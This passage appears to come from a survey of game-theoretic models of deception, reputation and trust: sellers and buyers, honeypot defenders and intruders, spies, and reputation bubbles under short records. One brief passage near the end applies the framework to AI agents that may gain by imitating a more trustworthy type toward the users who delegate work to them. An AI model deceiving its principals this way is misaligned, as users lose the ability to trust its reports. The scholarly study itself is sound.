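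A lie need not deceive anyone. If every seller writes "mint" for a camera that only works, and every buyer knows this, the word is false but buyers still learn the camera's condition. Sobel shows that this is a general feature of games in which messages don't directly affect payoffs. If the source swaps the messages it uses in an equilibrium and the learner adjusts her interpretation to match, the result is another equilibrium with the same outcomes. If the original messages conveyed anything useful, the source is lying under at least one such swap.

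A seller can also deceive without lying. He might truthfully say that the shutter fires at every speed and leave out the crack in the lens.

By this definition, the seller who lies half the time deceives the buyer even though she understands his strategy perfectly. When he calls a broken camera working, her estimate of the chance of a fault falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If he had admitted the fault, it would have risen to 1. Her beliefs are right on average over many cameras but wrong about this one. Sobel treats harm as a third concept, called damage. The source damages the learner if another message would have led her to a better decision.

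### Fooling a rational receiver

When the two sides' interests are completely opposed, equilibrium theory predicts that messages convey nothing. If a message did help the receiver, it would hurt the sender, who would do better to send an uninformative one. Yet people do fool their enemies, and *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) uses a simplified version of the D-Day landings as an example. The Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais, the Germans put too much of their defence there, and the Allies landed in Normandy.

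Crawford finds it puzzling that the Germans acted on a message an enemy could easily fake. He also wonders why the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, didn't pretend to aim for Normandy and then land at Calais, the more valuable site.

Crawford's explanation is that people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Many assume that senders tell the truth and receivers believe them, then work out a best response to that. Others go one or two steps further. They all act rationally on their beliefs about the other side, but those beliefs may be wrong. Crawford adds *sophisticated* players, who know how common each kind of reasoner is and respond to the whole mixture.

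If sophisticated players are common on both sides, messages do not affect the outcome. If they are rare, sophisticated senders choose the message that fools the most common kind of receiver. This message can also fool sophisticated receivers, because they cannot tell which kind of sender they face. When most senders are simple, a sophisticated receiver's best choice is the one that works against simple senders, and a sophisticated sender can anticipate it. Crawford also finds that no sensible equilibrium has sophisticated senders trying for the better prize, which fits the choice of Normandy.

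He supports this account with an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver did best by matching the true number, and the sender wanted a choice that was higher by 0, 1 or 2. With a gap of 2, equilibrium theory predicts that receivers ignore the report and choose 3. But senders exaggerated while still conveying some information, and receivers believed them more than they should have.

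Limited reasoning can produce this pattern. Suppose the true number is 1 and the gap is 2, so the sender wants the receiver to choose 3. A receiver who expects senders to add 2 will subtract 2 from the report. A sender who foresees this adds 4 and reports 5. The receiver then corrects for only half of the exaggeration and chooses 3.

### Adding a lie detector

So far the learner has had only the message and the prior. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector that sometimes raises an alarm when the source lies. The detector could be software that flags fake reviews, or a liar's own tendency to give himself away.

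Their main example comes from network security, where the defender is the source and an intruder is the learner. Some of the defender's computers are *honeypots*, decoys that no legitimate user touches, so any activity on them reveals an intruder. Real computers normally look busy and honeypots look idle, but the defender can disguise either. The intruder wants to attack real computers and leave honeypots alone, and the defender wants the opposite. The detector raises an alarm for 90 per cent of disguised computers and 30 per cent of undisguised ones. A correct decision is worth 15 to the intruder on a real computer and 22 on a honeypot.

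Because their interests are opposed, no separating equilibrium exists. The others depend on the share of honeypots:

| Share of honeypots | Defender | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | Makes all computers look busy, or all idle | Attacks everything |
| 9–19% | Makes all computers look busy | Attacks everything |
| 19–67% | Disguises some of each kind | Uses appearance and alarms |
| 67–83% | Makes all computers look idle | Attacks nothing |
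| Above 83% | Makes all computers look busy, or all idle | Attacks nothing |

In four of the five ranges, the intruder ignores a detector that catches nine disguises in ten. Suppose 15 per cent of computers are honeypots and all look busy. An alarm raises the probability that a computer is a honeypot only to about 35 per cent, because the many real computers set off false alarms. With these payoffs, the intruder should withdraw only if that probability is above 41 per cent.

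In the middle range both sides randomise. When 28 per cent of computers are honeypots, the defender makes about 53 per cent of the honeypots look busy and 9 per cent of the real computers look idle. The intruder believes a computer's appearance if it sets off no alarm, and disbelieves it five times in six if it does. The intruder is then right about three computers in four, disguised or not, so the defender gains nothing by disguising more or fewer of them.

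Pawlick and colleagues found that a better detector can help the deceiver when 10 per cent of computers are honeypots, and their formulas show how. In a network of 90 real computers and 10 honeypots, an intruder with the detector just described attacks all 100. Now suppose a better detector catches 99 per cent of disguises, with false alarms on 11 per cent of undisguised computers. The intruder starts to rely on it and attacks 81 real computers and one honeypot. The defender saves nine real computers but loses nine chances to trap the intruder, which is a net gain if an attack on a real computer harms the defender more than an attack on a honeypot helps. With 40 per cent honeypots, however, the defender in their example did best against the worst detector.

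The kind of error the detector makes also matters. Suppose that mistakes about the two types are equally bad for the learner, and that she is in the middle range, where she uses the detector. With a true-alarm rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 30 per cent, three messages in four are true. With rates of 70 and 10 per cent, only one in four is. The learner does equally well in both cases, because in the second she knows that most messages are false and allows for it. The false messages are still lies in Sobel's sense. For a given gap between the true-alarm and false-alarm rates, she did best in numerical tests when the rates of missed lies and false alarms were equal, but Pawlick and colleagues have not proved this in general.

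### Exaggeration that runs out of room

Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, ask when a learner can recover the truth from a source who exaggerates. Their game replaces the two types with a continuous scale. Suppose a camera's condition runs from 0 to 1 and the seller wants the buyer to overestimate it by an amount b. The seller's payoff falls by k times the square of the distance between his report and the truth, perhaps because he has to doctor the photographs to exaggerate.

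Where the seller always gives a better camera a higher report, the buyer can work out the camera's true condition despite the exaggeration. With b at 1/8 and k at 0.1, the seller reports a camera in condition 0.2 as about 0.78. A buyer who knows the seller's incentives can infer 0.2 from that report, so Zhang and Zhu call this part of the scale *undeceivable*. The seller still has to exaggerate, because the buyer would take an honest report of 0.2 to mean that the camera was in worse condition.

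The reports reach the top of the scale before the cameras do. Zhang and Zhu derive the condition at which this happens:

cut-off = 1 − (b/k) × (1 − e^(−k/b))

Here the cut-off is about 0.31. The undeceivable region cannot extend past this point and may end earlier. Sellers above the cut-off all report 1, so the buyer cannot tell their cameras apart by the report alone. If exaggeration cost ten times as much, the cut-off would rise to about 0.88. Only the ratio of k to b matters, so a larger conflict of interest has the same effect as a lower cost of lying.

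Even in the deceivable region, the seller may reveal something through his choice of words. In one example where the penalty for lying is very small, all sellers report 1, but their wording shows whether the true condition is above or below 1/4. A seller near that boundary doesn't want the buyer to overestimate by too much. If the buyer can also investigate, with evidence that is right 90 per cent of the time, her expected loss (the square of her error) falls from 0.04 to 0.02.

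### Players who learn the game

These equilibria assume that both players already know each other's strategies. In *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (2025), Xu, Chen and colleagues asked whether players could reach an equilibrium through experience. They used *fictitious play*, in which each player records how often the other has chosen each action and plays a best response to those frequencies.

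Their game also has honeypots, but real computers are a commitment type. A machine doing real work can't choose how busy to look, so only the honeypots choose. In one simulation, half the real computers looked busy. The intruder gained 30 by attacking a busy real computer and lost 110 by attacking a busy honeypot. If 28 per cent of computers are honeypots, the equilibrium rate at which honeypots pretend to be busy is

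(0.72 × 0.5 × 30) / (0.28 × 110) = 0.35

This formula is the same as the camera seller's, with busy real computers in place of working cameras. Xu and colleagues set the share of honeypots slightly above 28 per cent to avoid a borderline case and ran the game for 100,000 rounds. The honeypots' rate settled near 0.35, and the intruder came to attack 80 per cent of busy computers and no idle ones. The intruder's rates fluctuated only slightly after about 10,000 rounds. They also prove that play converges to the equilibrium if the defender avoids certain borderline values.

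The intruder in this model knows both the share of honeypots and how often real computers look busy, which helps it considerably. Each player also assumes the other will keep behaving as it has in the past, so the defender never holds back a deception now to make the intruder more trusting later.

*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which people were harder to deter than theory predicts for rational players. Participants played employees who tried to steal data from their company. In each trial they picked one of six computers, knowing that two security analysts were each watching one. The screen showed the reward for a successful attack on each computer, the penalty for being caught and the probability that an analyst was watching. After choosing, participants might see a warning that the computer was being monitored,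 and they could attack or withdraw. They completed 100 trials, in four rounds with different computers, and earned two cents a point.

The warning always appeared when an analyst was watching, and sometimes when none was. For each computer, the rate of false warnings was

(probability of monitoring × penalty) / (probability of no monitoring × reward)

One computer had a reward and a penalty of 5 points each and a 36 per cent chance of being monitored, so the warning appeared 56 per cent of the time when no one was monitoring it. Half of its warnings were false, so attacking after one gained nothing on average. The defender commits to these rates in advance, as in the definition of the Stackelberg value, and the theory assumes that an indifferent attacker withdraws. Such an attacker would attack in 33 per cent of trials.

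The 98 participants who saw these warnings attacked in 79.4 per cent of trials. Another 96 also learned how often each warning was false, and they attacked in 81.1 per cent. A third group of 96 saw no warnings and attacked in 98.4 per cent. The warnings therefore deterred some attacks, but participants who saw one still attacked nearly three times in four, equally often whether it was true or false. They showed no clear sign of learning over the four rounds.

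Cranford and colleagues built a model of memory that reproduced much of this behaviour. In the model, people remember what they expected to happen as well as what happened, so one success can keep them optimistic through several losses.

The gap between 79 and 33 per cent partly reflects the assumption about ties. The defender had set the rate of false warnings so that attacking and withdrawing were equally good, so a participant who ignored every warning lost nothing on average. Total points did not differ between the three groups. A slightly lower rate of false warnings would have made withdrawal the better choice and tested more clearly whether people respond to incentives, but it would also have protected fewer of the unmonitored computers.

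False warnings also affect later trials. Cranford and colleagues point out that a participant who ignores one and wins has less reason to believe the next, and that a scheme with fixed rates may never restore that belief. Neither the formula for false warnings nor the camera formula includes such effects. In the camera example, the seller and the buyer meet only once, so he loses nothing when she discovers the fault. If she might return with more money to spend, he has a reason to be honest about a cheap camera, like the enemy in Sobel's 1985 model of credibility, who tells the truth until a lie is valuable enough.

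## Repeated games in which reputation is built and spent

Economists analyse dealings between a seller and a returning buyer as a *repeated game with incomplete information*, in which the same players meet round after round and at least one has private information. The buyer is the learner in these models. She remembers every past round and uses Bayes' rule to update her belief about the seller's type, such as honest or opportunistic. A long honest record therefore increases her trust only if an opportunist would have been unlikely to produce it.

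### Hiding information or using it

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began this line of research in the 1960s with zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In their models, only one player knows which game the two are playing, and the other tries to work it out from the informed player's moves.

Suppose that every night a smuggler crosses a river by one of two bridges, and an inspector watches one of them. A customer waits beyond the same bridge all season. Only the smuggler knows which bridge it is, and the inspector initially thinks the two are equally likely. The smuggler earns 1 if he crosses the customer's bridge while the inspector is at the other, and nothing otherwise. Each morning the inspector learns which bridge he used, but not what he earned.

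If he always uses the customer's bridge, he earns an average of 1/2 on the first night and nothing after that, because she then knows where to stand. If he picks a bridge at random every night, she learns nothing. He is on the right bridge half the time, and she is elsewhere on half of those nights, so he averages 1/4 per night for the whole season. By the third night, hiding what he knows has earned him more in total, on average, than using it every night.

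Let p be the inspector's belief that the customer is beyond the left bridge. The *non-revealing value*, u(p), is the most the smuggler can guarantee himself per night if he behaves the same way wherever the customer is. In this game

u(p) = p(1 − p)

and he achieves it by using the left bridge with probability 1 − p.

Now suppose there is no customer. Each bridge has a scanner, one of the two is broken, and the smuggler knows which. He loses 1 if he uses the bridge with the working scanner while the inspector is there, and she receives the scanner readings only after the season. If p is her belief that the left scanner works, the non-revealing value is

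u(p) = −p(1 − p)

or −1/4 when she thinks both equally likely. But he can avoid any loss by always using the bridge with the broken scanner. She soon works out which one it is, and this doesn't help her, since a broken scanner catches nobody. He should therefore use his information openly.

He could also reveal part of what he knows. Suppose that on the first night he uses the left bridge with probability 3/4 if p's event is true and 1/4 if it is false. The inspector's belief then moves from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4, with equal probability, since Bayes' rule requires the new beliefs to average to the old one. His average payoff therefore changes from u(1/2) to the average of u(1/4) and u(3/4). With the customer, it falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. With the scanners, it rises from −0.25 to about −0.19, and full revelation raises it to 0.

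Aumann and Maschler's *concavification* theorem covers every such game. In a long game, the informed player's average payoff per round is the height, at the learner's starting belief, of a string stretched tightly over the graph of u. The graph of p(1 − p) is an arch, so the string lies along it and revealing anything lowers the informed player's payoff. The graph of −p(1 − p) is a bowl, so the string runs straight across at zero.

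He cannot do better because he can use his information only a limited amount before the learner has it too. Whenever he behaves noticeably differently in the two cases, her belief changes. The expected sum of the squared changes is at most p(1 − p), however long the game lasts. In almost every round of a long game, he must therefore behave nearly the same way in both cases, and he earns about u.

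The theorem assumes that the informed player is perfectly patient and that the learner sees his moves exactly. Anderson and Smith (2013), in *Dynamic Deception*, relax both assumptions. One of their examples is an army that prepares to invade at one of two sites while the defender gets only a blurred view of the preparations. How openly the army favours its preferred site depends on this ratio:

(interest rate × variance of the noise) / (most resources it can commit at once)

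The interest rate measures impatience, which in this example comes from the chance that the right weather will arrive and end the game. If the ratio is large, the army exploits its information as fully as it would in a single encounter, but if it is small, the army holds back when the defender's beliefs are in a middle range.

Waiting to use information can also make it more valuable. The tennis player Andre Agassi could read an opponent's serve, but he recalled that he had to ignore this for most of the match and save it for the important points. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), in *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, analyse a spy who may be intercepting a target's messages and who reveals the interception by acting on it. Each round without action makes the target less suspicious and more truthful, so a listening spy can gain more by acting. Once suspicion is low enough, the target sends only true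 messages and a listening spy acts immediately.

### An enemy who behaves like a friend

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) applies this reasoning to an enemy who gives good advice so that the learner will mistake him for a friend.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, give an example from the Second World War. German counter-intelligence captured radio transmitters belonging to the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and used them to keep sending Moscow accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false message at a decisive moment. The plan did not quite succeed, because the network's leader managed to send a warning.

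Ettinger and Jehiel use a version of Sobel's game in which the correct answer in each round is 0 or 1, with equal probability. The source knows the answer and makes a report. The learner picks a number between 0 and 1, loses the stake multiplied by the square of her distance from the answer, and then finds out the answer. The source is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever the learner loses.

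If she thinks the report is false with probability d, she does best to pick a number d away from the reported answer. An enemy then earns stake × d² by telling the truth and stake × (1 − d)² by lying. Once he lies, she knows he is an enemy and picks 1/2 from then on, so he earns a quarter of the stake in every later round.

Take two rounds, with stakes S₁ and S₂, and a learner who gives probability h to the source being a friend. If all enemies told the truth in the first round, she would believe the first report completely. An enemy would earn nothing from it and S₂ × h² from lying in the second. By lying in the first round instead, he would earn S₁ at once and S₂/4 later. All enemies therefore imitate friends in the first round only if

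S₂ × h² ≥ S₁ + S₂/4

Suppose h is 0.8 and the first stake is 100 dollars. If the second stake is 1,000 dollars, an enemy earns 640 dollars by imitation and 350 by lying early, so every enemy waits. If the second stake is 200 dollars, imitation earns 128 dollars and an early lie earns 150, so some enemies lie straight away. At this value of h, every enemy waits only if the second stake is at least about 2.6 times the first. If h is 1/2 or less, no second stake is large enough, because the learner would be too wary of the second report.

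When the condition fails, enemies spread their first lies over several rounds. An enemy must then earn the same total whichever of those rounds he chooses. For consecutive rounds with stakes S and S′ and probabilities d and d′ of a false report, this means

S × (1 − d)² + S′/4 = S × d² + S′ × (1 − d′)²

The left side is what he earns by lying now, and the right side is what he earns by telling the truth now and lying in the next round.

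The table gives the solution for five rounds when one source in five is a friend. All the figures are for a source that has not lied yet.

| Round | Stake | Belief that the source is a friend | Chance that the report is false | Chance that an enemy lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 39% | 48% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 31% | 46% |
| 3 | 1 | 47% | 20% | 39% |
| 4 | 1 | 59% | 8% | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 65% | 35% | 100% |

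The learner is most confident that the source is honest in round 5, yet she relies on his report much less than in round 4 because she knows that any enemy who is still unexposed will lie when the stake is highest. Only 14 per cent of enemies wait until then to lie. If the last stake were 10 instead of 5, the share would rise to about 18 per cent. No stake could raise it above 25 per cent, because enemies with clean records would then outnumber friends and the learner would expect the last report to be false.

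A rule that links lying to trust alone would miss the pattern in the table, where enemies lie less as trust rises in the first four rounds because a larger stake is still to come. One of the sellers in *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) follows such a rule, passing off a poor product as a good one with a probability equal to the buyer's trust divided by a constant. With a constant of 2, he lies 40 per cent of the time when trust is 0.8 and 10 per cent when it is 0.2.

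Ettinger and Jehiel tested the theory on students in Paris. Their game had 20 rounds, and the fifth had five times the usual stake. One source in five was a computer that always told the truth. The human sources earned money by misleading the learners. They had to lie in about half of the rounds but could choose which. About 27 per cent of the human sources told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth round, almost twice the equilibrium share. The learners trusted the fifth report too much, and sources who used this tactic earned more than those who didn't.

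The proposed explanation is that many learners knew that human sources lied half the time overall and assumed that this rate applied to every round. After four true reports, such a learner raises her estimate of the probability that the source is a computer from 20 to 80 per cent, and puts the chance of a lie in the fifth round at only 10 per cent. An enemy who waits until then to lie earns about 4.4 over the first five rounds, compared with 2.4 if he lies at once. Ettinger and Jehiel found that their data fitted a model in which three-quarters of players reason this way. The model doesn't explain why use of the tactic fell to 5 per cent when the game ended straight after the fifth round.

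### How quickly honesty earns trust

The enemy in Sobel's model wants the learner to do badly. But many opportunists only want to keep their position, and their concern for reputation can benefit the learner.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) describes a board that fills a post for five terms. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. A more effective candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a 1/3 chance that he shares its preference. If he doesn't, he gets 2 per term in office from the board's policy and 3 from his own; out of office, he gets 1 from his own policy.

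The board would choose the safe candidate for a single term, but over five terms it hires the effective one for at least the first four. Even if he disagrees with the board, he follows its policy for three terms, has a 50 per cent chance of doing so in the fourth, and follows his own policy in the fifth. He waits because switching to his own policy in the third term would earn him 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, while following the board's for another term earns him 2 and leaves him in a position worth 4, for a total of 6. The board earns about 4.2 on average, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate.

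In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a more general result that limits how long a learner can keep distrusting a source who behaves honestly. Suppose the learner assigns a prior probability of 0.01 to the source being an honest commitment type. In each round, she relies on his report if she thinks it is at least 50 per cent likely to be true, and she always learns afterwards whether it was.

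Whenever she distrusts a report, she must have thought it less than 50 per cent likely to be true. The honest type would have told the truth for certain. By Bayes' rule, a true report in such a round therefore more than doubles her belief in that type:

0.01 → 0.02 → 0.04 → 0.08 → 0.16 → 0.32 → 0.64

True reports in other rounds never lower it. After six of these surprises, she thinks the source is at least 64 per cent likely to be the honest type, so she trusts every later report until he lies. The six rounds need not come at the start or in a row. In general, the number of rounds in which honesty meets distrust is at most

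ln(1/prior) / ln(1/threshold)

where the threshold is the probability of truth she requires. Even with a prior of one in a million, the limit is only 19 rounds at a 50 per cent threshold.

The argument depends only on what the learner sees, so an attacker who imitates the honest type gets the same guarantee. If he earned 1 from each true report she relied on, he could be sure of at least 994 over 1,000 rounds. A patient source can therefore average almost as much as he would if he could promise honesty and be believed. He can also betray her in a valuable round, but only once under the same identity, because a single lie shows her that he is not the honest type. A count-based trust weight built on a long record would barely fall after one lie.

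The learner can make this betrayal harder by requiring more certainty when the stakes are high. If she requires a 99 per cent chance of truth before buying a Leica, a surprise raises her belief by little more than 1 per cent, and the limit rises from six rounds to 458.

All this assumes that she learns whether a report was true even when she did not rely on it. That holds for a weather forecast, but a buyer who declines a camera never finds out whether it worked. Pei (2021), in *Trust and betrayals*, points out that the seller's guaranteed payoff can then fall to zero, because he has no way to show that he is honest if nobody buys from him.

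### Reputations that fade

Often a learner never finds out for certain whether a source lied. Suppose that 10 per cent of cameras arrive broken when the seller is honest, because of damage in the post, and 60 per cent when the seller cheats. A buyer who is 99 per cent sure that a seller is the honest type, and who expects an opportunist to cheat, will still be 94 per cent sure after receiving one broken camera. An opportunist is tempted to cheat because the buyer will probably blame the post. But if he cheats in every sale, after about six sales the buyer will typically think he is as likely to be an opportunist as the honest type.

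Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that an opportunist always loses a false reputation eventually if certain conditions hold:

- Every outcome the learner might see is possible whether or not the source cheats, so no single outcome proves a lie.
- Cheating changes how often the outcomes occur, so she can detect it over many rounds.
- She has a single best response to the honest type, and an opportunist would gain by cheating if she responded in that way.

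She cannot remain unsure of his type forever. If she did, her belief would have to settle down, which could happen only if the opportunist's results came to resemble the honest type's. She would then treat him as honest. But because her belief would barely move, he would lose almost nothing by cheating, so he would cheat, and his results would no longer resemble the honest type's.

This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee, which concerns a patient source's earnings from the first round onwards, because he can earn most of what he wants before his reputation disappears. The theorem also sets no limit on how long that disappearance takes. In Anderson and Smith's model of noisy observation, the expected time until the truth comes out completely is infinite.

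### When every seller gains from betrayal

These results depend largely on the honest commitment type, since a learner who gave it no chance would have no reason to reward a good record. Pei studies the case where every type of seller would gain by cheating a buyer who trusts him. The types differ only in how much they lose by being honest, and a long line of buyers can see the seller's complete history.

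The seller in the earlier Stackelberg example, who earned 1 from an accurate sale and 2 from a fraud, fits this model. We can call him the tempted seller and add a steadier seller, who also earns 2 from a fraud but earns 1.6 from an accurate sale. Buyers don't know which of the two they face.

As before, buyers need at least half of the sales to be accurate, and the tempted seller's Stackelberg value is 1.5. The steadier seller's is 1.8. Pei proves that the most a very patient seller can earn per round in equilibrium is

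his Stackelberg value × (steadier seller's payoff from honesty / steadier seller's Stackelberg value)

The fraction is 1.6/1.8, or about 0.89, so the steadier seller can earn up to 1.6 and the tempted one up to about 1.33. The tempted seller could earn at most 1 if buyers knew his type. He gains because buyers think he might be the steadier type, but neither seller reaches his Stackelberg value, so there is no deception bonus.

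The steadier seller has no steadier type to imitate. For buyers to trust him, he must be willing to be accurate whenever they buy, and being accurate every time earns him at most 1.6. He could earn more by sometimes cheating only if buyers could see that he cheated no more often than promised. They see only individual sales, so the equilibrium has to deter extra cheating by reducing trade after too much of it. The lost trade lowers the tempted seller's payoff as well.

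Pei constructs an equilibrium that comes close to these limits. At first buyers always buy, and both sellers mix accurate sales with fraud, though the steadier one is accurate more often. An accurate sale improves a seller's reputation and a fraud damages it, so the tempted seller can cheat, rebuild his reputation and cheat again. When his reputation is almost perfect, he always cheats. This phase ends when buyers become sure that they face the steadier seller, or when a seller has cheated too often. After that, buyers either get an accurate sale or do not buy.

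In every equilibrium that comes close to the maximum payoffs, neither seller cheats at a constant rate. A buyer who assumed a fixed error rate would therefore be wrong even about the better seller. Pei's model also has equilibria with low payoffs, including one in which nobody ever buys.

### Feigning another type

An attacker may gain more by misleading the learner about what he wants than by pretending to be honest. Suppose rangers know that a poacher is active but not whether he is after elephants or antelope. If he wants elephants, he might set his first snares among the antelope and wait for the patrols to move there.

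*Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker who may feint to hide which targets he values. A defender divides a limited number of guards among several targets, and the attacker chooses one target in each round. His type determines what each target is worth to him. After every attack, the defender uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about his type. The update accounts for feints because it uses each type's equilibrium strategy, which includes any feints that type would make.

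They solved randomly generated games with two or three rounds and recorded how often the attacker feinted, meaning that he passed over the target with the highest payoff in that round. When the attacker had two possible types, he feinted most when the defender was uncertain about his type. If the defender was already nearly sure, one misleading attack could not shift its belief enough to make up for the payoff he gave up. He also feinted more when there were more targets, because he had more ways to mislead and more to gain from it. He feinted less as the number of guards approached the number of targets, since a defender that can guard everything doesn't need to know what he wants.

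Adding a third round made first-round feints more common because the attacker had longer to benefit from them. An attacker who feinted in the first round often did so again in the second, while one who hadn't was likely to start only when the defender thought his true type improbable.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much the defender gained by allowing for deception in games with three rounds, five targets and two types. A defender that updated its beliefs but assumed the attacker always chose the best immediate target lost heavily to an attacker that planned ahead. When the defender allowed for deception, both its loss and the attacker's gain shrank sharply.

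Nguyen and colleagues identify one special case in which the attacker has no reason to feint. The game has two targets, two types and one guard, and the defender announces its allocation before each attack. They prove that if the defender does not choose its announcements at random, the game has an equilibrium in which the attacker takes the best target every time. They have not extended the proof to larger games.

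### What the learner has to know

All these learners start with a list of possible types, a prior probability for each and a description of what each type wants. A type missing from the list stays at probability zero whatever the evidence. If the only honest type on a buyer's list never makes a mistake, the first time a careful seller overlooks a fault, she will conclude that he is dishonest. She could add an honest type that is accurate 95 per cent of the time, but an opportunist could imitate that type too and choose which 5 per cent of his descriptions to falsify.

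The predictions of a reputation model can change completely with the commitment types it includes. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of Reputation Effects in Repeated Games with Contracts*, studied two long-lived players who can sign binding agreements. He showed that one can add types to any prior over commitment types, without raising the total probability of commitment types, so that almost any efficient division of the gains becomes possible in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what he could secure alone.

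A mistake about the attacker's payoffs can be just as serious. In the five-round example, the learner expects 35 per cent of final reports from sources with clean records to be false. Suppose enemies gain twice as much as she thinks from misleading her in that round, perhaps because a third party is paying them. Waiting now earns an enemy about 4.5, and lying in the first round earns 3.6, so every enemy waits and 80 per cent of the final reports are false.

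People rarely know their opponents' payoffs, and Ettinger and Jehiel withheld them from the learners in their main experiment. When they revealed the human sources' payoffs, behaviour in the first two games was much the same as in the main experiment, and players showed some signs of learning only after that.

Even with the right types and payoffs, the learner may not be able to compute the equilibrium. Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm needed more than 24 minutes for a game with three rounds and five targets, because the number of possible histories grows quickly. *The Confidence Game* (2026) applies the same framework to people who delegate work to AI agents. The user holds beliefs about the agent's type, and the agent may gain by imitating another type. Such a user might deal with an agent hundreds of times, far more than the two or three rounds that Nguyen and colleagues could solve.

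## Short records and averaged trust scores

The buyers in these games remember every round, but most real trust systems keep only recent behaviour or reduce it to a single number. Dellarocas analyses systems, similar to those of eBay and Yahoo, that show roughly how many good and bad ratings a seller received in its most recent transactions. Knutsen (2024) notes in *Endogenous Prices in Markets with Reputational Concerns* that Amazon's summary of a seller's performance covers only the last 12 months.

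One proven lie exposes an opportunist permanently if the record is complete, but if it is short, he can behave well until the lie drops out of the record and then start lying again.

### Lies that expire

In *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) study a market in which each new buyer sees only the seller's last few rounds. The payoffs from the earlier Stackelberg example show how a cycle can arise. An accurate sale gives the seller and the buyer 1 each, while a fraud gives the seller 2 and the buyer −1.

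Suppose each buyer deals with the seller once and sees whether his last three descriptions were accurate, including those of cameras he didn't sell. She doesn't know how long he has been trading. One seller in ten is always accurate, and the rest are very patient opportunists. One equilibrium is:

| Accurate descriptions since the last visible lie | Chance that the buyer buys | Chance that an opportunist lies |
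|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 93% | 50% |
| No lie visible | 100% | 100% |

A buyer who can see a lie in the seller's record knows that he is an opportunist. She is still willing to buy because he is rebuilding his record and half of his descriptions are accurate, so she breaks even on average. Buyers become more willing to buy as the lie gets older, which gives the seller just enough reason to keep rebuilding.

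Once an opportunist's last lie has dropped out of his record, it looks the same as an honest seller's. Opportunists have a clean record only one round in 15, so a buyer who sees a clean record puts the chance that the seller is honest at about 63 per cent and buys. If the seller is an opportunist, he cheats her and the cycle begins again. He averages about 1.07 per round, slightly more than the 1 he would get by always being honest.

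Liu and Skrzypacz call this pattern a reputation bubble. Informed buyers "ride and drive up" the bubble at the expense of later buyers who can no longer see the lie.

*Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu, 2011) models buyers who pay to look up a seller's past behaviour, so how far back they can see depends on how much they are willing to spend. An opportunistic seller builds his reputation until even the longest search would miss his last betrayal, then exploits the buyers who trust him most.

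Short records also make reputations last. Buyers eventually learn an opportunist's type from complete but noisy records, but if they see only a short window, a lie can count against him only until it drops out of that window. Pei (2022), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, states the resulting guarantee for Liu and Skrzypacz's model. If the window is long enough, a patient seller can expect, after any history, almost as much as he would earn if he were honest but untrusted for one window and then trusted permanently.

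### When rebuilding is cheap

Honesty costs the seller in the table less when buyers distrust him, because he gives up the extra profit from fraud only if someone buys. That happens 53 per cent of the time just after a lie and every time when his record is clean. According to Knutsen, this is why rebuilding a reputation can be cheaper than maintaining one.

Buyers can remove this advantage if they set the price. Suppose a good camera costs the seller 60 dollars more to supply than a bad one, and buyers see only his last sale. After a bad sale, the next buyer can still buy but pay slightly over 60 dollars less, so the seller gains nothing by cheating. Knutsen shows that in every efficient equilibrium with buyer-set prices, the seller always supplies high quality and buyers always buy, however long the record is. When the seller sets the price, the efficient equilibrium has cycles.

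Pei considers the opposite case, where the seller loses more by being honest when buyers distrust him, perhaps because wary buyers haggle over every fault he admits. If buyers see only the last round, the seller has no reason to cycle. Tomorrow's buyers will see only what he does today, so his future depends on that and not on whether today's buyers trust him. Since honesty loses him more when buyers distrust him, if lying is worthwhile when they trust him, it is even more worthwhile when they don't. He would therefore never rebuild trust. Pei proves that in every equilibrium a patient seller then earns at least about as much as he would if he could credibly promise to be honest, even if honest types are very rare.

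This result fails if buyers can also see whether the previous buyer bought. Pei constructs equilibria in which buyers nearly always copy one another and the first one refuses to buy. Suppose an honest round without a sale costs the seller as much as an honest sale earns him, and he discounts future income by 1 per cent per round. After an honest round in which nobody bought, the next buyer trusts him with a probability of about 1 per cent, so he can expect to wait about 100 rounds for a sale. A seller who discounts by 0.1 per cent can expect to wait about 1,000. In both cases, the losses during the wait cancel the profit from the trust he eventually earns.

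### Seeing only the totals

A count of honest and dishonest acts contains the same information as the full sequence when the window is one round, but it hides the order when the window is longer. For the longer case, Knutsen cites another result of Pei's, that a patient seller can still earn a high payoff from buyers with short memories, provided the buyers cannot see the exact order of his actions.

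Hiding the order also makes it harder for buyers to respond to a lie. Suppose an opportunist repeats the same sequence of descriptions, so that his last ten always include exactly four lies. A buyer who sees the order can work out whether the next description will be false. A buyer who sees only the totals puts the chance of accuracy at 60 per cent and buys, since she needs only 50 per cent. If buyers refuse to deal with anyone who has five lies, the opportunist has a reason to stop at four.

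He couldn't do this with a one-round window, where his record is either entirely honest or entirely dishonest. A longer window can therefore leave buyers with more fraud even though more of them see each lie, because a single lie gives a buyer less reason to refuse.

### Erasing bad reviews

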